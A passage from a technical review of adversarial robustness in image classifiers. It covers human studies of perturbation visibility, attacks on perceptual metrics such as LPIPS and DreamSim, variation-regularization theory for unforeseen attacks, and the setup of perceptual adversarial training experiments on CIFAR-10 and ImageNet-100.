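| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) | 68.6% |
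| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) | 98.4% |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label as similarly visible, and they use the medium ones for their accuracy tests on ImageNet-100. The description fits the L-infinity, L2, JPEG and StAdv attacks, which range from 11% to 17% at the medium bound, but not ReColorAdv, at 42%. With 670 answers, the sampling error is at most about four percentage points, or somewhat more because five people judged each pair. The gap between ReColorAdv and L-infinity is therefore real, but the gap between PPGD and L-infinity could be chance. At the medium bounds, the colour changes a classifier faces are much more visible than the pixel noise. The fairest match for the medium L-infinity attack is ReColorAdv at its small bound, with 14%.

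The L-infinity row also bears on the usual bound of 8/255. On these photographs, participants noticed that perturbation 39% of the time.

Comparing PPGD with LPA tests LPIPS directly, because both attacks limit the same AlexNet-based distance. At a bound of 0.5, participants answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs, a threefold difference under the same bound. LPA was also more visible at the other two bounds. Either LPIPS doesn't measure something that makes LPA's changes easier to see, or PPGD's images are further below the bound.

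LPA's advantage over PPGD is much smaller when the two attacks are about equally visible than when their LPIPS bounds are equal. PPGD at a bound of 1 is about as visible as LPA at 0.5 (25% against 27%), and it succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% for LPA. At equal LPIPS bounds, PPGD succeeded only 68.6% of the time.

### What a correlation of 0.94 can show

Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the mean LPIPS distance for each attack with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and slightly lower when it used an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. They also tested L2 distance and SSIM, an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. AlexNet gave the best match, and even untrained networks with random weights did better than L2.

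The correlation uses averages over attacks, so it is weak evidence about single images. Suppose an attack produces ten images, all at an LPIPS distance of about 0.4, and people always see the change in three of them and never in the other seven. The attack enters the calculation as one point, at 30%, and the correlation can be high even though LPIPS doesn't separate the three images from the seven. This variation matters because PAT applies its bound to each image separately. Laidlaw and colleagues released the image pairs and the answers, so an image-by-image analysis is possible, although five answers per pair give only a rough measure of visibility.

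The design also guarantees some correlation between distance and visibility, because the study used three bounds for every attack, and raising an attack's bound makes its images both more visible and more distant by any measure. This raises the correlation for L2 distance too, so AlexNet's higher correlation does suggest that LPIPS is better than L2 at comparing one kind of attack with another.

Laidlaw and colleagues report no human study on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller. The ImageNet-100 results don't carry over, partly because the CIFAR-10 experiments measure distance with a different AlexNet. On ImageNet-100, participants noticed 45% of LPA's changes at a bound of 1. PAT also uses a bound of 1 with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but it is unknown how visible changes of that size are there.

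### Attacks on LPIPS itself

The study used images from attacks on classifiers. An attacker can also attack the metric itself by searching for a change that people barely see but that produces a large LPIPS distance.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, did this with BAPPS, the collection of human judgements that Zhang and colleagues gathered for LPIPS. Each item consists of a reference patch, two distorted versions of it, and people's judgements of which looks closer. Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 items on which all five judges agreed. They then perturbed the closer version until the measure rated it as more distant than the other.

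AlexNet-based LPIPS agreed with the judges on 11,303 items before the attack. PGD reversed 78% of these judgments while changing no pixel value by more than about 4/255. The distances of the two versions had differed by 0.17 on average before the attack, so the reversals did not depend on near-ties. StAdv reversed 41%. An attack that changes only one pixel reversed 82%, although that pixel may well be visible in a 64 by 64 patch. Ghildyal and Liu checked visibility by calculating the average pixel error and inspecting the images themselves, but they ran no study with participants.

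Other measures were more robust. PGD reversed only 24% of the correct results from plain L2 distance and 21% of those from DISTS, a neural measure that compares structure and texture. So not every distance built on a neural network is as fragile as LPIPS. Before the attack, DISTS agreed with the judges 91.3% of the time, nearly as often as LPIPS at 92.4%.

These results mean that some nearly invisible changes probably lie outside PAT's training bound. They don't show that such changes fool a PAT-trained classifier, because the perturbations in this experiment were chosen to distort the distance and may not change a classifier's predictions.

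### R-LPIPS and its attack on PAT models

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) measured how large an LPIPS distance a small perturbation can produce. For each validation image in ImageNet-100, they searched within an L-infinity bound of 0.05 for the change that moved AlexNet's features furthest. Nearly every perturbed image had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its original.

Ghazanfari and colleagues cite the PAT study for their claim that people can see a change at a distance of 0.5, but the study found no such threshold. At an LPIPS bound of 0.5, participants answered "same" 91% of the time on PPGD pairs and 73% of the time on LPA pairs. The perturbations may also have been easier to see than Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, and participants in the PAT study noticed 39% of L-infinity attacks at just 8/255.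 Ghildyal and Liu's smaller perturbations are better evidence that LPIPS overreacts to invisible changes.

R-LPIPS, the sturdier distance that Ghazanfari and colleagues propose, keeps AlexNet as it is and retrains only the weights that the original LPIPS gives to each channel. The training applies adversarial training to BAPPS:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L_{ce}\Big[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big].$$

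Here $x$ is the reference, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are its two distorted versions, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to $x_0$, and $h$ records which version people preferred. The distance $d_w$ uses the channel weights $w$, and $g_\theta$ is a small network that predicts people's preference from the two distances.

R-LPIPS improved modestly on LPIPS under attack. When the attacker perturbed both versions by up to 8/255, agreement with people rose from 68.9% to 73.7% on distortions made by neural networks, but only from 63.5% to 63.9% on traditional distortions. Agreement on clean images fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. New weights can reduce the influence of the channels that are easiest to manipulate, but the perturbation still changes AlexNet's activations as before.

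Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked the two CIFAR-10 models from the PAT paper using PPGD and LPA, with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS and the bound still at 0.5. This change lowered the AlexNet-bounded model's accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The self-bounded model's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 3.1% under PPGD and from 2.1% to zero under LPA. They conclude that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by R-LPIPS.

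That conclusion depends on what a distance of 0.5 means in R-LPIPS, and Ghazanfari and colleagues did not calibrate it against human judgement. They took the 0.5 bound from LPIPS and call the perturbations invisible based on a few example images. Their training method doesn't fix the unit of distance either. If the weights shrank until every distance halved, $g_\theta$ could compensate and the predictions would stay the same, but a bound of 0.5 would then allow images that were previously at a distance of 1.

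Their own results suggest that R-LPIPS distances are indeed much smaller. Even the perturbations they found by maximizing R-LPIPS within the L-infinity bound of 0.05 had distances far below 0.5. A bound of 0.5 therefore allows all of those perturbations and probably much larger ones. Accuracy may have fallen because PAT models fail on invisible changes that LPIPS wrongly excludes, or because the new attack makes bigger changes. To find out which, researchers would have to show the attacked images to participants and lower the R-LPIPS bound until the new attack was no more visible than the old one.

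### No agreed threshold

Other researchers use different cut-offs for LPIPS. *T-MLA* (2025), a paper on attacking image compression, puts the visibility threshold at 0.01. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats images as similar below 0.2 and as clearly different above 0.3. Some of this spread may come from the use of different versions of LPIPS.

*RAID* (2025), a test set of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, uses L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 with a mean LPIPS distance of 0.09. A cut-off of 0.2 would class the perturbed images as similar to the originals, while a cut-off of 0.01 would class the changes as visible. *RAID* treats the low distance as a sign of less measured distortion but doesn't claim that people can't see the changes. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of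 image quality, on the grounds that individual measures can give conflicting results on adversarial images and that attackers can optimize against them.

### DreamSim and LipSim

DreamSim is more accurate than LPIPS on clean images and at least as vulnerable to attack. It joins the outputs of three large image networks into one vector $f(x)$ and defines the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is trained on human judgements from NIGHTS, a collection of image triplets, each with a reference and two variations.

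*LipSim* reports that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS triplets. When an attacker perturbed the reference image by an L2 distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. At an L2 distance of 2, it fell to 0.9%. In the PAT study, participants answered "different" for only 8% of pairs perturbed within an L2 bound of 2.4, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. Those perturbations had a different target, but this suggests that people would miss most of the *LipSim* perturbations too.

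LipSim, the distance proposed in the same paper, limits by design how far a perturbation can move it. It uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than the input does, measured in L2 distance. If every output vector also has length 1, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is just their dot product. A perturbation $\delta$ of the first image then changes the distance by

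$$\big|\langle f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1),\,f(x_2)\rangle\big|\;\le\;\|f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\|_2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2.$$

The first step holds because $f(x_2)$ has length 1, and the second because the network is 1-Lipschitz.

The same reasoning certifies individual verdicts. Suppose a reference image lies at distance 0.2 from one variation and 0.3 from the other, and the vectors of the two variations are 0.5 apart. The margin is 0.1, so no perturbation of the reference smaller than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse the verdict.

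DreamSim's own networks are not 1-Lipschitz, so the researchers trained a new network on ImageNet to imitate DreamSim's output. They then tuned it on NIGHTS with a loss that encourages a large margin between the two distances. The new distance agreed with people on 72.2% of triplets after an L2 attack of size 2, but its 85.6% agreement on clean images was lower than DreamSim's.

The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. The version trained for the widest margin is certified to judge 66.4% of triplets correctly at an L2 radius of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42. PAT's medium L2 bound on ImageNet-100 is 4.7. The inequality above rules nothing out at that size, because a cosine distance can't exceed 2.

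During the imitation stage of LipSim's training, the new network was given images with altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, and had to reproduce DreamSim's output for the unaltered versions. This makes the distance less sensitive to colour. A classifier trained within a LipSim bound would therefore probably be trained on strongly recoloured images, which could help it against colour attacks, but people would easily notice many of those changes.

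### Stronger tests of the sturdier distances

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares these distances under the same attack, a 100-step version of PGD that perturbs the reference image. The table gives each distance's percentage agreement with people on NIGHTS. The last row is CLIP adversarially fine-tuned with FARE, then tuned further on NIGHTS.

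| Distance | Clean | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim (widest margin) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |

R-LPIPS and LipSim improve on DreamSim under attack, but both still give the wrong answer on most triplets at an L-infinity bound of 4/255. At that bound, Robust CLIP's agreement with human judgments drops by about ten points, and it loses almost nothing on clean images. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain its lead, because more attack steps made little difference, a gradient-free attack was no more effective, and large enough perturbations reduced agreement to zero.

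Adversarial fine-tuning even improved agreement with people on clean images. It raised one CLIP model's agreement from 87.2% to 90.6% before any tuning on NIGHTS. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning suppresses features that mean little to people and that an attacker can easily change.

The triplets in NIGHTS vary in pose, perspective, foreground colour and the number and shape of objects, so they test whether two plainly different pictures seem alike. Agreement on NIGHTS therefore doesn't show that a distance predicts what people notice. BAPPS uses blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted patches, which comes closer to testing whether people can see a change. On BAPPS, the fine-tuned robust CLIP model's agreement fell from 74.9% on clean patches to 30.2% under the L-infinity attack. All these attacks perturb pixels within L-infinity or L2 bounds, so they don't show how the distances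 respond to an attacker who changes colour or texture. Nobody appears to have tested R-LPIPS, LipSim or robust CLIP in a same-or-different study like the one behind PAT, so anyone training with one of them would have no measured basis for choosing a bound.

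## Theory: when robustness to one attack should carry over to another

Even a well-chosen perceptual bound excludes some attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked how much worse a model can do against these attacks than against the ones it trained on, and whether training can limit the difference when the attacks are unknown. They derived an upper limit on the increase in loss and based variation regularization on it.

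### What counts as unforeseen

For each image $x$, the source threat model allows a set $S(x)$ of images and the target threat model allows a set $T(x)$. Both sets include $x$ itself. For any threat model $N$, the adversarial loss of a classifier $f$ is

$$L_N(f)=\underset{(x,y)}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(f(x'),y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and the mean runs over all the images the classifier might meet. A trainer can only average over the training images, which gives an estimate $\hat L_N(f)$.

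Dai and colleagues call an adversary foreseen if the target set contains nothing outside the source set. The attacker then has no options that were missing in training, so $L_T(f)\le L_S(f)$. An adversary is unforeseen if the target set strictly contains the source set for practically every image. $L_T(f)$ is then at least as large as $L_S(f)$, but we can't tell how much larger from the source loss alone.

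This definition is narrower than that of Kang and colleagues, who call an attack unforeseen if the defence's designer didn't know about it. Under Dai and colleagues' definition, StAdv alone is not an unforeseen target for a model trained on L-infinity perturbations, because each attack can produce images the other can't. They therefore use the union of the two attacks as the target. They also object that PAT's LPIPS bound contains a large part of the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues called unseen. On CIFAR-10 this is only partly true, since those attacks moved images an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, above the training bound of 1.

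The generalization gap is the difference between the loss $L_T(f)$ that the attacker will cause and the loss $\hat L_S(f)$ that the trainer can measure. Dai and colleagues split it into a threat-model part, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, and a sample part, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on attacked training images, 0.9 on new images under the same attack, and 2.4 on new images under the target attack. The total gap is 1.9, of which 0.4 comes from the new images (the sample part) and 1.5 from the new attack (the threat-model part). Earlier theory had studied the sample part, which usually shrinks as the training set grows, but adding training images under the same attack need not reduce the threat-model part.

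Dai and colleagues say that a training method generalizes to unforeseen attacks if, with high probability, both parts stay within set limits. The limit for the threat-model part depends on the target. It should be small for changes that people can't see, and it may be infinite for an attacker who can replace the whole image.

### Variation and the main bound

Split the classifier into two stages, $f(x)=g(h(x))$. The feature extractor $h$ turns an image into a vector of features, and the top classifier $g$ turns the features into class scores. The variation of $h$ over a threat model $N$ is

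$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\underset{(x,y)}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

For each image, the attacker can reach a region of feature space. The width of that region is the largest distance between any two points in it, and variation is the average of these widths over images.

The main theorem limits the threat-model part of the gap:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

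Here $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast a function can change. The loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the distance the scores move, and the scores move by at most $\sigma$ times the distance the features move.

The proof is short. For one image, let $x_1$ be the alteration in $T(x)$ with the highest loss and $x_2$ the one in $S(x)$ with the highest loss. Then

$$\ell(f(x_1),y)-\ell(f(x_2),y)\;\le\;\rho\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

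The target contains the source, so $x_2$ also belongs to $T(x)$. The last distance therefore can't exceed the largest distance between any two images in $T(x)$, and averaging over images gives the theorem.

For the cross-entropy loss, $\rho=\sqrt2$. The loss's gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, and its length is at most $\sqrt2$.

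A toy extractor for images with two pixel values, $h(x)=Wx$ with $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, triples the first value and leaves the second unchanged. Under an L2 source bound of 0.5, two allowed images can differ by at most 1. Their features differ most when the whole difference is in the first value, so the variation is 3. Under an L2 target bound of 1, two images can differ by up to 2, so the variation is 6. If the features serve directly as class scores, the theorem limits the increase in cross-entropy loss to $6\sqrt2$, or about 8.5.

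This bound is loose. When the source and target are identical, the gap is zero, but the bound for a radius of 0.5 is still $3\sqrt2$. Dai and colleagues prove a tighter version that replaces variation with a directed Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance in feature space from any image in the target set to its nearest image in the source set. In the toy example, the worst target image has features (3, 0) and the nearest source image has features (1.5, 0), so the distance is 1.5 and the bound falls to about 2.1. This version is also zero when the two threat models are identical. But calculating it requires both sets, so a trainer who doesn't know the target can't minimize it.

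### Expansion functions

The trainer can't compute $\mathcal V(h,T)$ either. Training can reduce only the source variation $\mathcal V(h,S)$, so the argument needs a link between the two. Dai and colleagues supply it with an expansion function $s$, an idea they take from research on models that face new kinds of data. It must satisfy

$$\mathcal V(h,T)\le s\big(\mathcal V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the class the trainer chooses from}.$$

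The function must also increase with its argument, never fall below it, and approach zero as the argument does. If such a function exists, low source variation guarantees low target variation. In the toy example, $s(x)=2x$ works for any matrix $W$, because doubling the radius of an L2 ball doubles the variation of every linear extractor.

If the source allows no perturbation, an expansion function generally doesn't exist. $S(x)$ then contains only $x$, so the source variation is zero for every extractor. A penalty on source variation therefore has no effect in training without attacks. The target variation can still be positive, and no function with $s(0)=0$ can bound it. The only exception is a class of extractors whose outputs don't change under the target attack either, such as extractors with constant output.

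Dai and colleagues prove that for linear extractors and $L_p$ bounds (a family that includes L2 and L-infinity), an expansion function exists and is a straight line through zero. The source is an $L_p$ ball, and the target is the union of that ball with another such ball. The theorem assumes that the ratio between the most and the least that $W$ can stretch a vector is at most $B$.

The proof compares two estimates. With L2 balls of radius $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2$ is the larger, the source variation is at least $2\epsilon_1$ times the smallest stretch. The target variation is at most $2\epsilon_2$ times the largest stretch. Dividing one by the other gives

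$$s(x)=B\,\frac{\epsilon_2}{\epsilon_1}\,x.$$

For the toy matrix $B=3$, so the formula gives $6x$, three times the true $2x$. For other pairs of distances, the slope can also depend on the number of pixel values $n$. The corners of an L-infinity ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from its centre as its faces are, so moving from an L2 source to an L-infinity target can multiply the slope by up to $\sqrt n$. Dai and colleagues checked this on 100 random linear extractors, with an L2 source of 0.01 and an L-infinity target of 0.05. The smallest slope that held for all of them rose from about 21 at $n=25$ to 39 at $n=100$, compared with upper limits for any linear extractor of 25 and 50.

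The theorem concerns $L_p$ balls, but it extends to colour attacks because variation over a set can't exceed variation over a set that contains it. If a recolouring attack shifts no channel by more than 25/255, all its images lie inside an L-infinity ball of that radius. For a linear extractor, variation under that attack is then at most 25/8, or about three, times the variation under the usual bound of 8/255. Even an attacker who can make any change can raise a linear extractor's variation to at most 32 times that under the usual bound, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. So a linear extractor always has an expansion function in this setting, but a slope of 32 would make the guarantee nearly useless.

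### From the bound to a training penalty

Combining the theorem with an expansion function gives

$$L_T(f)\;\le\;L_S(f)+\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(\mathcal V(h,S)\big).$$

Adversarial training already reduces the first term on the right. Because $s$ is increasing, the trainer can reduce the second without knowing the target, simply by lowering the source variation. If $s$ is a straight line, the second term is a constant times $\mathcal V(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the weight on variation and average over the training images, which gives the objective of variation regularization (VR):

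$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

To compute the penalty for an $L_p$ source, Dai and colleagues randomly perturb two copies of the image within the bound. They then use ten steps of projected gradient descent, without the label, to push the copies' features as far apart as possible. For PAT-VR, where the source is an LPIPS bound, they adapt Fast-LPA in the same way.

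PAT uses a better source threat model with an existing training method, whereas VR changes the training method for a given source threat model.

The bound justifies the form of the penalty but not the strength used in practice. For a model trained on L-infinity perturbations, the measured slope is 1.72 when the target perturbations have twice the training radius. Taken literally, the bound then gives $\lambda=1.72\sqrt2$, or about 2.4, whereas Dai and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 1 in their main experiments, which added VR to ordinary adversarial training.

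Where the penalty applies also matters. The main experiments with variation regularization treat the whole network as $h$, so the features are the class scores and $\sigma=1$. A penalty on an earlier layer can fall without improving the bound. If the network divides its features by ten and the final layer multiplies them by ten, the penalty falls tenfold while every prediction stays the same. The bound doesn't improve because $\sigma$ rises tenfold, but the training objective doesn't include $\sigma$. With a penalty on the scores, shrinking them makes the classifier less confident, which usually increases the loss term in the objective.

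### Dropping the containment assumption

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of new attacks after deployment and fine-tunes the model each time. The set of perturbations allowed by one such attack rarely contains the set allowed by another, so the paper proves a bound for any two threat models $C_1$ and $C_2$. It adapts the bound from *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022), which considered a single attack.

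Let $h$ now be the whole network, and let

$$A_j(x)=\max_{x'\in C_j(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

be the furthest that attack $j$ can move the scores from those of the clean image. Name the attacks so that $C_1$ causes the larger loss. For $n$ images drawn at random, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$L_{C_1}(h)-L_{C_2}(h)\;\le\;\rho\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(A_1(x_i)+A_2(x_i)\big)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}},$$

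where $M$ is the largest value the loss can take. The same expression also limits the gap between the loss under the union of both attacks and the loss on clean images.

The 2022 proof compares two attacked images directly and needs both to lie in the target set. The key step in the 2025 proof is to compare each attacked image with the clean image instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two attacked images is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image, and each of those distances involves only one attack.

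The last term accounts for sampling error. With $M=1$, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, it is 0.014. It should be twice as large, because the proof treats each image's difference in loss as lying in a range of width $M$, when the difference can be anywhere from $-M$ to $M$. The theorem also assumes that the model was fixed before the images were drawn, so it doesn't strictly apply to a penalty computed on the training images.

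The theorem requires a loss that is both Lipschitz and bounded, which is more restrictive than it looks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues concede that cross-entropy is unbounded, and point out that the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is bounded. But the 0–1 loss isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps when the scores cross a decision boundary. The theorem can apply to cross-entropy if the network's scores are bounded, though $M$ may be very large. Neither this theorem nor the 2022 theorem directly limits the drop in accuracy.

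The bound suggests a penalty on how far an attack can move the scores from their clean values. This is adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), which averages that distance over the training images:

$$R_{\mathrm{ALR}}=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;A(x_i),$$

where $A$ is defined like $A_j$ above, for the attack used in training.

An older method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalizes the distance between the scores of a clean image and an attacked one, but it uses the attacked image with the highest loss instead of the one whose scores differ most from the clean image's.

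If the defender already knows both attacks, as in fine-tuning, ALR can reduce both terms of the bound. If one attack is still unseen, ALR directly reduces only the known attack's term. For example, if the known attack contributes 3 and the unseen one 10, cutting the first to 1 lowers the sum only from 13 to 11. A larger improvement requires the unseen attack's term to fall too, an assumption the expansion function made explicit in 2022. The 2025 theorem doesn't require containment, but it doesn't explain why robustness should carry over to an unknown attack.

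### How ALR and VR are related

ALR searches for one altered image and measures from the clean one, whereas VR searches for two and measures between them. For the same network and threat model, the two penalties never differ by more than a factor of two. Since the clean image is itself an allowed choice for $x''$, VR is at least as large as ALR. For the other direction, the triangle inequality gives

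$$\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\le\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x)-h(x'')\|_2.$$

Neither term on the right can exceed the maximum that ALR uses, so averaging over images gives

$$R_{\mathrm{ALR}}\le R_{\mathrm{VR}}\le 2R_{\mathrm{ALR}}.$$

Both limits can be reached. In the toy example with radius 0.5, the attacker can move the features by 1.5 in either direction, so ALR is 1.5 and VR is 3. For $h(x)=|x|$ at $x=0$, moving either way raises the output, so both penalties equal 0.5.

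A weight of $\lambda$ on VR therefore corresponds to a weight between $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$ on ALR. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compare the two in initial training using weights of 0.2 for VR and 0.5 for ALR. At those weights, ALR is the heavier penalty for any given network, so the comparison isn't between penalties of equal strength.

### Do neural networks behave as the theory needs?

The 2022 paper acknowledges that its bounds can be loose and that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. Its measurements are relevant to both questions. They were all made on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50.

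Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal adversarially trained 15 of these networks for each of two sources, some with VR and some without. They saved 21 versions of each, 315 checkpoints per source, and measured the variation of every checkpoint over the source and the target. They then drew the lowest straight line through zero that lay above all the points. The slopes were:

| Source | Target | Slope |
|---|---|---|
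| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | source plus L2, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| L2, 0.5 | source plus L-infinity, 8/255 | 16.12 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.14 |

Any finite set of points with positive source variation lies below some line through zero, so only the slopes of these lines are evidence of a link between source and target variation. Three of the slopes are small, which means that no checkpoint combined low source variation with much higher variation over the corresponding targets. If this holds for similar networks, lowering source variation should help against those targets. The link is much weaker from an L2 source to an L-infinity target.

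Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal suggest that the lines appear because neural networks are piecewise linear. Piecewise linearity isn't enough. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

$$h(x)=\max(0,\,x-0.5)+\max(0,\,-x-0.5),$$

and data consisting of a single image at $x=0$. Within a source radius of 0.5 the output is always zero, so the source variation is zero. Within a target radius of 1 the output reaches 0.5. No expansion function can cover a class that includes this network. A large image classifier could in principle behave in the same way, flat around every image up to the training bound and steep beyond it. Whether it does depends on what training produces, which a theorem about the whole class can't settle.

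The measured slopes also differ from those of a linear network. If a network were linear across each image's target set, doubling the radius would double the variation, but the slopes for the two doubled radii are 1.72 and 1.14. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 reaches an L2 distance of about 1.7, or 3.5 times the L2 source radius, so a linear network could not have a slope above 3.5 in the third row. At least one checkpoint reached 16.12. Either that checkpoint's outputs change much faster outside the L2 ball than inside it, or the search underestimated its source variation.

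Gradient descent finds only a lower limit on variation, so it may well underestimate the true value. A test of the bound's predictions also suggests underestimation. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal used the slopes to predict the cross-entropy loss on each target, for one model without VR and one with it. Each cell below gives the predicted loss, then the measured loss.

| Source | Target | Without VR | With VR |
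|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 12.85 / 2.44 | 3.64 / 1.76 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 / 0.93 | 2.64 / 1.27 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 9.87 / 5.13 | 3.05 / 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 18.52 / 2.65 | 5.38 / 1.77 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.91 / 1.93 | 1.16 / 1.51 |
| L2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 16.51 / 12.26 | 4.88 / 2.10 |

A classifier that gave each of the ten classes the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30, under any attack. Ten of the twelve predictions exceed that value, so they guarantee less than uniform guessing would achieve. The other two, both for the doubled L2 radius, are below the measured loss, so they can't be valid upper limits. In the regularized case, the loss rose by 0.66 from source to target. By the theorem, that rise requires a target variation of at least $0.66/\sqrt2$, or 0.47, but the fitted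 line gives only 0.23. The theorem is sound, so the measurements must be off, most likely because the search missed about half of the variation over the larger ball. If the search used the training settings of ten steps of length 0.075, neither image could move more than 0.75 from its random starting point, which may be too little in a ball of radius 1.

The penalty can help even when the predictions are loose. VR lowered the measured loss on five of the six targets but raised it from 0.93 to 1.27 on the L2 target of 0.5. In a separate test of L-infinity-trained models, the gap between source and target loss shrank steadily as $\lambda$ increased.

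A smaller loss gap can come from lower confidence alone. Dividing all the class scores by ten divides variation by ten and flattens the loss under every attack, without changing any decisions. Something similar probably happened here, since VR cut the L-infinity model's source variation from 4.90 to 0.98 and raised its source loss from 0.93 to 1.26. The L2 model's drop under StAdv from 12.26 to 2.10 must also partly reflect fewer confident mistakes. Accuracy is a better test of whether VR works because it doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor, and it rose on most of the targets.

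There is less evidence for attacks other than pixel noise. With either source, a straight line also covers the points for StAdv as a target. In a smaller test of 60 models with StAdv as the source, a single line fitted poorly because target variation rose steeply while source variation was still very low. Networks that barely react to small spatial shifts can therefore still react strongly to pixel noise. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal published no such plot for ReColorAdv or for an LPIPS-bounded source, so the link that PAT-VR relies on is unmeasured.

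The slopes also depend on training. With an L-infinity target, 300 randomly initialized networks had smaller slopes than the trained ones. A line fitted to one set of models may therefore not hold for models trained differently, including those trained with a stronger penalty.

One experiment has tested the 2025 bound directly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues took networks trained on L2 perturbations and fine-tuned them for 25 passes through the data to add robustness to StAdv. They compared runs with no penalty, with ALR, and with a penalty based on random noise that takes less compute. In all three runs, the gap between union loss and clean loss rose and fell with the distance that the two attacks could move the scores, and both the gap and the distance were smaller with a penalty. The gap still widened during fine-tuning in every run, because the clean loss fell faster than the union loss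 in the runs with a penalty, and the union loss rose in the run without one. Fine-tuning included both attacks, so the experiment supports the bound for known attacks but doesn't test whether it extends to unseen ones.

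## Training experiments with perceptual adversarial training

Theory doesn't establish how well a trained network's robustness transfers to unseen attacks, so the evidence for PAT is mainly experimental. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers with PAT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and tested them on attacks not used in training.

### The set-up

Every classifier in the comparison was a ResNet-50. Training ran for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or 90 through ImageNet-100, and the training attack took ten steps per image. In testing, PPGD and LPA took 40 steps because each step takes a lot of computation, and the paper reports 200 steps for the other attacks. But the test commands in the team's code repository, *perceptual-advex*, run StAdv and ReColorAdv for only 100 steps on CIFAR-10. A shorter search may miss some adversarial examples, so the CIFAR-10 scores for those two attacks could be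 slightly too high.

On CIFAR-10, the test bounds were 8/255 for L-infinity, 1 for L2, the original papers' bounds for StAdv and ReColorAdv, and an AlexNet distance of 0.5 for PPGD and LPA. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium bounds from their human study and added the JPEG attack. The PAT training bounds on CIFAR-10 were 0.5 for the self-bounded version and 1 for the AlexNet version. On ImageNet-100, the training bound was 0.25 for both versions.

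### Results on CIFAR-10

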